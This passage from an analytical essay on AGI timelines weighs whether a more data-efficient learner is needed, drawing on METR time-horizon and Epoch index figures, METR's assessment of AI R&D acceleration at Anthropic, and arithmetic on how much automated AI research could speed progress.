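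In the two-route model, if the present route never leads to AGI and development takes three years after the discovery, this view requires a yearly chance of discovery of about 0.7% to keep the chance of AGI within ten years at 5%. It is hard to be that confident about a discovery whose timing is supposed to be unpredictable. But Bouchard lists six unsolved problems, including data efficiency, generalisation, planning and reliability. If AGI required solving all six, and each independently had a 5% chance of being solved each year, the chance of solving them all within seven years would be less than one in a thousand. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the problems are independent. Data efficiency and generalisation probably are not, because a learner that generalised further from each example would need fewer examples.

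Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a system that can learn as well as a person, and become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. His forecast covers both discovery and development. He doubts that 100 times more scale would transform everything. CTech reports that his company had raised $3 billion and that he thought it had enough computing power to show that its approach was right. He has not said what the approach is, so outsiders cannot judge which end of his range is more plausible.

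The reader who thought a prototype could spread within a year took an intermediate position, expecting AGI to follow from making language models about 100 times larger, with or without a breakthrough. Without one, the reader expects AGI to learn deep new skills slowly and not to lead quickly to superintelligence. On this view, the learner would affect the date of the first AGI less than how quickly superintelligence followed.

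### Progress without a known jump in data efficiency

Capabilities have grown quickly while most of the gap in data has remained. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably.

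The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks, shows a similar trend. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra, 13 months later, scored 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 points a year of the previous two years.

The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

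METR's figure depends heavily on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 with models from all developers, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step up followed by the old rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't test those. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement.

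The public does not know how Anthropic sped up, so the company's progress does not show that a more efficient learner is unnecessary. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. Better data efficiency could be among the causes. The results show rapid progress without a *known* jump in data efficiency, which is weaker evidence against step 4, the claim that poor generalisation holds AI back, than it first appears.

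Results from ordinary work are also less impressive than benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google. He found that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, because it had not published comparable figures, so his findings and METR's may both be right.

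One explanation for Naam's result supports step 4. Developers can train models on many clearly specified tasks like those in benchmarks, whereas real projects contain unfamiliar problems with few examples. But real projects also involve vague instructions, slow feedback and results that are hard to check, and a learner that inferred rules quickly would help with only some of these difficulties.

### Could automated researchers find it?

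Patel says the leading laboratories plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel left open whether AI that lacks human sample efficiency can solve the remaining problems. But he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026.

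Automated research would change the inputs to the two-route model. To use illustrative numbers again, if it raised the yearly rate of discovery from 5% to 50% and cut development from three years to one, the expected saving on a five-year present route would rise from 0.1 years to 2.3. But automated researchers would also improve present methods. If they cut that route to two years, the expected saving would be only about 0.2 years, and most of the speedup would come from automation.

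Searching for a data-efficient learner suits automation in some ways, because training a small network on 100 million tokens is cheap and a program can score the result. Data-hungry systems have also done original work where attempts are easy to check. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in a form that a computer can verify line by line. But a computer can't similarly verify that a learning method will keep its advantage in a model thousands of times larger. The gains from practice on cellular automata largely disappeared when other researchers merely improved the starting values.

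Choosing which expensive experiments to run takes what forecasters call research taste, which is itself a form of learning from little data. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in research taste in a straight line and got a Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic employees' estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028.

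Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even a large gain for individuals may not speed up a company as much. If 60% of a project's time is work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other 40% is spent waiting for training runs, the whole project goes about 2.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only 2.5 times faster unless it also shortened the wait.

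METR guessed that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration came from AI, which Lifland and colleagues translate into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. This is a good reason to revise the models, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself.

For AI progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to speed up research by more than the next improvement gets harder. Suppose every doubling of AI's ability takes twice as much research as the last. If a doubling makes research 1.5 times faster, the next one takes a third longer, and progress slows. If it makes research 2.5 times faster, the next one takes a fifth less time, and progress accelerates. A single year in which progress doubled could occur in either case.

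There is direct evidence that the process still depends on people. Anthropic's staff told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It also found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major obstacle over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

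If automated research takes off, the forecast by Lifland and colleagues leaves little time between a Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. If that second step requires a data-efficient learner, the automated researchers would have to develop it within months. AI that still learned from enormous amounts of data would already have sped up the search for it.
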